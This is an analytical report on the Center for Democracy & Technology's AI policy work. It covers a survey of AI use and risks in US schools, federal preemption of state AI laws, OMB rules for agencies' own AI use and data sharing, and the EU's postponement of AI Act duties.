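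In the NPR story, Laird described the findings as correlations and suggested a cause for one of them. Teachers who used AI for many purposes were more likely to report a large data breach at their school (28%, compared with 18% of those who used it least). Laird, a former data privacy officer, believes that schools run more risk of a breach the more data they share with AI systems. That explanation is plausible. For romance, CDT comes closest to an explanation with its finding that 31% of students who talk to AI for personal reasons do so on a device, tool or software from their school. This gives schools a reason to care, but a school laptop can open almost any website, and the figure doesn't show that lessons led any student to an AI companion.

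Laird's more general defense is that schools can only prevent risks they acknowledge, and that they should listen to what students tell them. This is a fair argument for precautions such as training. Showing that less AI use in class would protect students would require a different study, such as one that followed the same students as their schools adopted AI, or one that measured schools' AI use from their records.

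### Who answered the survey

The sample probably overrepresents students with an IEP or a 504 plan, which CDT does not discuss. Of the 1,026 students who answered the question, 394 (38%) said they had one. About 15% of public school students were in special education in 2022–23, according to federal statistics, and 504 plans add a few percent more, so the true share is probably just under 20%. Students with plans use AI more and worry about it more, which raises CDT's totals. The last column below recalculates each total as if these students made up 20% of the sample.

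| Statement | With a plan | Without a plan | CDT's total | Total at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has back-and-forth conversations with AI | 73% | 63% | 67% | 65% |
| Has them at least once a week | 50% | 30% | 38% | 34% |
| Feels less connected to the teacher when using AI in class | 57% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Says AI exposes students to extreme views | 49% | 25% | 35% | 30% |

The changes are small. CDT did not publish separate answers to the romance question for students with and without plans, but if students with plans were twice as likely as others to say yes, the 19% would fall to about 16%.

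Reweighting works only if the students who reported a plan have one. Some may not know what a 504 plan is. But a third of the parents, a separate group who should know, also said their child had a plan, so students' confusion probably doesn't fully explain the result. The online panels may have attracted families of disabled children, or people who tick boxes carelessly. Careless answers would be the more serious problem, because the same people could also be inflating the figures for rarer items, such as romance, and weighting wouldn't correct that.

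The higher use among disabled students may well be real. Education Week (2026) reported on a Common Sense Media survey in which teenagers with an IEP or 504 plan were more likely than others to customize AI tools for their learning needs. AI may help these students as well as put them at risk.

### How the figures compare with other surveys

CDT's figure of 85% for teachers' AI use is at the high end of survey estimates. A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation found that 60% of teachers had used an AI tool for their work that school year, according to National Parents Union's *National Parent Poll* (2026). Bellwether's *Agency in the Algorithm* (2026) cites a RAND survey in which 53% of English, math and science teachers used AI for planning or teaching. CDT counted any teacher who picked at least one item from a list that included adaptive testing and remote proctoring,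 so a teacher could qualify without having used a chatbot. A quarter of teachers said that AI had appeared in a tool they already used. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a survey for IBM, asked a similarly broad question and found that 84% of educators had some experience with AI tools. Langreo's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026) reported that educators' use held steady over the past year, so differences in definition probably explain more of the gap than differences in timing.

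CDT's figures for student AI use are often lower than those from other sources. Its 50% for school use is close to the 48% that RAND found for homework in May 2025, in a group that also included middle school and college students. RAND's figure had reached 62% by December, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026). Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* puts the figure at up to 84% of high school students by mid-2025. The American Prospect reported a Pew Research Center finding that around 30% of teenagers use chatbots daily. In CDT's survey, about 11% of all students had back-and-forth conversations with AI every day. A student who asks a chatbot one quick question a day could count as a daily user for Pew but not for CDT.

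Definitions matter even more for companionship. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), Common Sense Media's press release for its 2025 survey of teenagers, reported much higher use than CDT's 42%, even though CDT's figure includes use by students' friends. Yet 46% of the teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey viewed companions mainly as tools or programs, and only 9% used one as a friend or best friend. Using an AI companion is different from treating it as a companion, and neither survey supports a precise national figure.

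CDT's student survey also leaves out students below ninth grade. Nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion, according to newer Common Sense Media data that Chatterjee (2026) reported in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*.

### Training, faster adoption or bans

CDT wants schools to keep the useful applications of AI while preparing staff and students for the harmful ones. Laird says students should know they are talking to a tool with known limitations, and calls their current training "very basic". Only 17% of students had learned about the general risks of AI from their school, and 14% about what to do when a tool goes wrong. CDT's case for better training does not depend on AI in class causing the harm, because teachers need to know how to help a student who depends on a chatbot wherever the habit began. Teachers and students who received training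 mostly called it helpful, but CDT has not tested whether it changes what they do.

Nine organizations wrote to Education Secretary Linda McMahon when the survey came out. They asked the Education Department to apply its July 2025 guidance on responsible AI to the grants and research programs it runs under President Trump's order on AI education. The request is modest, since the department has already published these principles. K-12 Dive noted that the department had closed its Office of Educational Technology earlier that year, and that district leaders doubted the department could carry out its AI plans.

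Supporters of faster adoption can point to the benefits teachers report in CDT's survey and to polling of parents. In a September 2026 National Parents Union poll, 77% of parents wanted public schools to teach students to use AI tools effectively, and 85% supported teaching AI safety, according to Rubin's EdSurge article *Survey*. In the supporters' view, students will use AI anyway and are better off learning with a teacher. But parents can want schools to teach about AI without wanting it in every lesson. In CDT's survey, 72% of parents thought they should be able to opt their child out of classroom AI tools, while only 43% of teachers agreed.

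Others want schools to stop using AI, at least for younger children. The Century Foundation's *Americans Are United Against the Tech Takeover of Public Schools* objects that AI assistants arrived on school devices with little oversight or input from parents. Stanford SCALE says schools are buying AI tools quickly, often with little independent evidence of their long-term effect on learning. Parent groups have campaigned for bans in New York City and Los Angeles. In September 2026, New York's public schools began a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students through eighth grade, while high school students get AI literacy classes twice a year.

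A ban can keep chatbots out of lessons and off school accounts, but much of the behavior that worries CDT happens elsewhere. *Schools Are Banning AI. Students Are Using It Anyway*, which covers a November 2025 survey by the University of Southern California, reports that teenagers use AI for schoolwork regardless of their school's policy. New York's moratorium could still help answer the question CDT's survey leaves open, if researchers compare the city's middle school students with similar students in districts that kept AI.

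## Who should make AI rules: CDT on Washington, the states and the European Union

States and cities have written most of the American rules specific to AI, such as New York's law requiring audits of hiring software. The technology industry and the Trump administration want federal law to override, or preempt, many of these rules. CDT has resisted preemption in Washington, where Congress has passed no general AI law to replace the state and local rules. The European Union, where CDT Europe works, has a general AI law but has postponed much of it.

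### From the moratorium to a federal floor

In late May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state and local enforcement of laws against AI harms. A later Senate version required states to accept the moratorium to receive some federal broadband money. Eric Null, director of CDT's privacy and data project, objected that states would have to choose between getting communities online and protecting their residents. In its June newsletter, CDT (2025) rejected every version of the moratorium because Congress had enacted no comprehensive protections of its own. It also warned that the measure could block enforcement of state civil-rights laws.

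The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. A day earlier, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz had reportedly reached a compromise, but by evening Blackburn was a lead sponsor of the amendment to strike the provision, according to *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC. CDT got the result it wanted, but nobody can say how much difference it made, because more than 50 other groups had signed one of its letters and some governors also opposed the moratorium.

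In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, according to a report on moratoriums and preemption by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Congress dropped that too, after state legislators, attorneys general and the public objected. President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11 after a draft leaked on November 20, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

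The order created a team at the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and it withheld part of the federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". It also told the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to challenge state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs" by treating such changes as a deceptive business practice. According to Arroyo's summary for the legal site Lawfare, the order asked White House advisers to propose a preemption law to Congress that would exempt state rules on child safety, data centers and the state's own purchasing. The summary lists no such exemption for laws on discrimination in hiring.

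Travis Hall of CDT told the New York Times that a president cannot preempt state laws by executive order, since only Congress can. That is correct, but the order relies mainly on lawsuits and money, either of which can deter a legislature even if no court strikes down a law. Givens, CDT's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the order was "designed to chill state-level action". CDT (2025) collected both comments in its December newsletter. The order did not deter Connecticut, where the legislature passed a broad AI law in 2026 and the governor signed it despite the industry's request for a veto.

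On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to enact a national standard by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* notes that the framework would generally preempt state AI laws but spare states' ordinary laws protecting children. Blackburn's own 291-page draft would override conflicting state laws except for stronger protections for minors, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. The 99–1 vote therefore did not reject every form of preemption.

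Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published another draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. A coalition letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), approved of its transparency rules and training money but argued that Congress should not have to ban state regulation to get them. WLF (2026), a pro-business legal foundation, concluded that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

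The two sponsors spent seven weeks narrowing their draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would require the largest of them to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits and report serious incidents. The July text barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on the same subjects. On November 19 Trahan released a summary that replaced this with "floor preemption", which lets more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

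Suppose federal law gave a developer 15 days to report an incident and a state gave it three. The developer would have 15 days if federal law fully preempted the state's, but only three if federal law set a floor that states could exceed. A floor answers CDT's objection that people would lose protection, but it gives companies much less of the uniformity they want.

Most of CDT's AI work would also fall outside the bill, whose duties concern catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, not hiring software or schools. Trahan's office published praise for the July version in *What They're Saying*, which quoted neither CDT nor the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the industry group campaigning for a single standard. One supporter, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, wanted a guarantee that state laws would stay in force until their federal replacements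 were ready.

Congress had passed neither a federal standard nor a moratorium by early December 2026. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differing state laws to remain after the midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

### What differing state laws cost

A company that sells one AI product nationwide must either build it to satisfy the strictest state or maintain several versions. Large companies can spread that cost over many customers, while a start-up may avoid some states. In ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025), Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation called the Senate's vote a setback in the race with China. He argues that China pursues a coordinated national strategy while American companies must work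 through conflicting state rules.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Around $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises output, and Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA supplied those assumptions itself. Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. The number of laws is weak evidence of conflict between them, because a law on sexual deepfakes and a law on hiring tests can both apply to the same company without making either harder to obey.

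Colorado's 2024 AI law is a better example of the problem. As passed, it required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unintentional discrimination. It also entitled people to notice that AI was involved, reasons for a decision against them and a chance to appeal. These protections resemble what CDT wanted for job applicants in New York. But a national employer would have had to run a separate process for Colorado or extend the same rights to everyone. Colorado's legislators also had doubts about the law and postponed its start from February to June 2026.

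In his order, Trump singled out Colorado's law and argued that it could force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal ones. This describes hiring software poorly, because an employer doesn't falsify anything by replacing a color-matching game with an equally valid test that color-blind people can take. His argument is stronger if a developer must adjust an accurate prediction because groups differ in the outcome being predicted, and a law against disparate impact can pressure developers to do this.

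CDT's argument is also incomplete. It says that harms from AI are well documented and that state action is necessary to prevent them. The harms are real, but that doesn't prove that state laws reduce them, and New York's experience with hiring audits shows how little a law can achieve when employers can decide that it doesn't cover them. If many of the preempted laws worked as badly as New York's, people would lose less protection from preemption than CDT implies.

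Supporters of preemption can also argue that one predictable rule would serve everyone better while Congress drafts a permanent law. That argument depends on Congress passing that law, and so far the record favors CDT. If the moratorium had passed in July 2025, states would already have gone 17 months without enforcing their laws and without a federal law to replace them. Companies would also have had less reason to bargain over audits and incident reports, because preemption is what they most want from Congress and the main thing lawmakers can offer in return.

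CDT objects to weak federal law as well as to the lack of one, so it would not necessarily accept preemption even if Congress did act. In April 2026 business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, backed a federal privacy bill as a single national framework. Null objected that the bill was modeled on the most industry-friendly state laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Consumer advocates feared that it would remove stronger state protections. In its newsletters on the moratorium, CDT never says how strong a federal AI law would have to be to fairly replace the states' laws.

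### AI inside the federal government

Washington also sets rules, through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), for how its own agencies use AI in work such as detecting fraud. CDT welcomed the Biden administration's draft of these rules, including its requirement for impact assessments, in *Comments on OMB-2023-0020 Draft Guidance for Agency Use of AI* (2023). The final memo of March 2024 required agencies to assess a system before using it, disclose the systems they were using and notify people of negative effects, according to EPIC's *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024).

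The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI, largely because of unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing. Much of Biden's structure survived, including the chief AI officers, the council that brings them together, the governance boards inside agencies and the public inventories of AI uses, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* reports that Quinn Anex-Ries, a CDT policy analyst, saw these similarities as a sign of growing consensus about good practice.

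The new memo merged Biden's risk levels into a single "high-impact" category, according to the consultancy ML Strategies (2025). Agencies must still test high-impact systems, assess their effects and give people a way to appeal. But the memo dropped Biden's separate requirements that agencies look for discrimination, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and let them choose a human instead where practicable. The loss of notice matters most for appeals, because someone refused a benefit has little reason to challenge the software if nobody tells them it was involved.

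Anex-Ries reviewed the results a year later and was less positive. Agencies were adopting AI quickly, often with fewer resources, unclear requirements and ideological pressure, and CDT (2026) described the outcome as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". This is consistent with the earlier praise, because a memo can require an impact assessment without providing funding for the staff to do it.

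CDT's sharpest conflict with the administration is over personal data. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, compiled large amounts of government data and fed it into AI systems. CDT does not object to using AI against fraud, but argues that agencies have done this for years with tools aimed at specific kinds of fraud, and that these tools work better than a mass search because their operators understand the quirks of each dataset. CDT also objected in June 2025 when state Medicaid data reached the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Elizabeth Laird, who directs its schools research, told NPR that people would miss out on life-saving benefits if they feared the government would use their information against them.

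The SAVE database shows why the original purpose of data matters. The government built it to help officials check whether immigrants and naturalized citizens qualify for benefits. DHS now wants to use it to look for ineligible voters, and CDT warns that out-of-date records could lead to eligible citizens losing their vote or coming under investigation. An invented example shows the scale of the problem. Suppose a state has one million registered voters, of whom 100 are not citizens, and the database is right about 99.9% of the citizens. Even if it catches all 100 noncitizens, it also flags about 1,000 citizens:

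share of flagged voters who are citizens = 1,000 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 91%

The same error rate would do less damage in a benefits office, where the applicant is present and can produce a newer document. Officials can still check voter rolls at that error rate, but they should contact each flagged person and verify the record before acting, even if the accuracy sounds excellent.

States hold much of the information that federal agencies want, so CDT has been helping state civil servants apply existing privacy protections. CDT needs the states here for a different reason than in the preemption dispute, since a state can limit what it hands over even if it has never passed an AI law.

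CDT wants strong federal agencies as well as strong state laws. In January 2026 Givens testified to the House Committee on Education and the Workforce that AI systems should be lawful and fit for purpose. According to CDT's *The India AI Impact Summit, New AI Developments, and More*, Givens also stressed that the FTC, the EEOC and the Education Department must function well enough to issue guidance and enforce the law. By then the EEOC had taken down its guidance on hiring software and the Education Department had closed its technology office. CDT's defense of the states matters more while those agencies are retreating.

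### The European Union's delay

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few practices and places its heavier duties on high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and education. CDT Europe has criticized the exceptions for police and migration authorities. For example, the Act generally prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, but permits it for purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Police and migration authorities also register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database, so outsiders have trouble learning which systems to question.

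CDT Europe raised a related objection while experts were drafting the code of practice for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. It requires them to assess four named risks, including cyberattacks and loss of human control, but leaves them more discretion over risks to fundamental rights such as privacy and equality. CDT Europe opposed ranking the risks this way. A company can test a model for hacking ability before release, whereas discrimination depends heavily on how customers use the model, which supports the ranking. But the company is often the only party that can examine the model itself, which is a reason to require it to look for bias as well.

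The Act also gives injured people limited redress. They can complain to a national authority, but the Act creates no right to compensation. CDT Europe (2025) devoted its session at that year's Mozilla Festival to these limits.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the Act as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The amendment, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed most duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Job applicants in the European Union must therefore wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections against bad hiring tests, although European privacy and discrimination law still applies.

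Jahangir (2025) reported in *What Is Europe Trying to Achieve With Its Omnibus and Sovereignty Push?* that the Commission said the changes were necessary to make its digital laws work in practice. Companies argued that they could not comply without clearer standards and guidance, according to a Reuters report cited in HackerNoon's *EU's AI Omnibus*. They had a point, since the Commission released new draft guidance on high-risk systems less than three months before the original deadline, according to CDT Europe's May bulletin (2026). A company that had built its compliance program earlier might have had to rebuild it.

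In *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the law firm Kennedys described the proposal as changing timing and procedure but not the substantive duties. Others disagreed. Under the proposal, a provider that decided its system was exempt from the high-risk category would no longer have to register that decision. The EU's data protection authorities advised against this because it would weaken accountability, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. Without registration, regulators and journalists would have no public list of companies that exempted themselves.

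*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Jacques Delors Centre, a research institute in Berlin, also found that the proposals changed the substance of the law. It criticized the Commission for skipping a comprehensive impact assessment and relying on one-sided estimates of savings. In *AI Omnibus*, ECNL, a European civil-liberties group, called the delay of duties for high-risk AI systems the most consequential change and said it had opposed the delay from the start.

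CDT Europe had a more mixed view of the proposal. It thought some amendments would help authorities work together and would define the enforcement powers of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, but said others "significantly dilute fundamental rights protections". The final deal went largely against the rights groups. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* concludes that it delayed the high-risk duties and weakened public transparency, and argues that the Commission should have produced guidance and supported enforcement instead of reopening the law. Late guidance was a good reason for some delay, but the Commission was responsible for much of that guidance, and its lateness harms the people the Act protects.

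The postponement differs from the American moratorium because Europe's duties are already law and have a starting date. The Act is also close to the single rulebook that CCIA wants. Because it sets the same core duties in every member state, one amendment was enough to postpone them across the whole EU. National governments have limited room to fill the gap, although the Act lets them adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favorable to workers.
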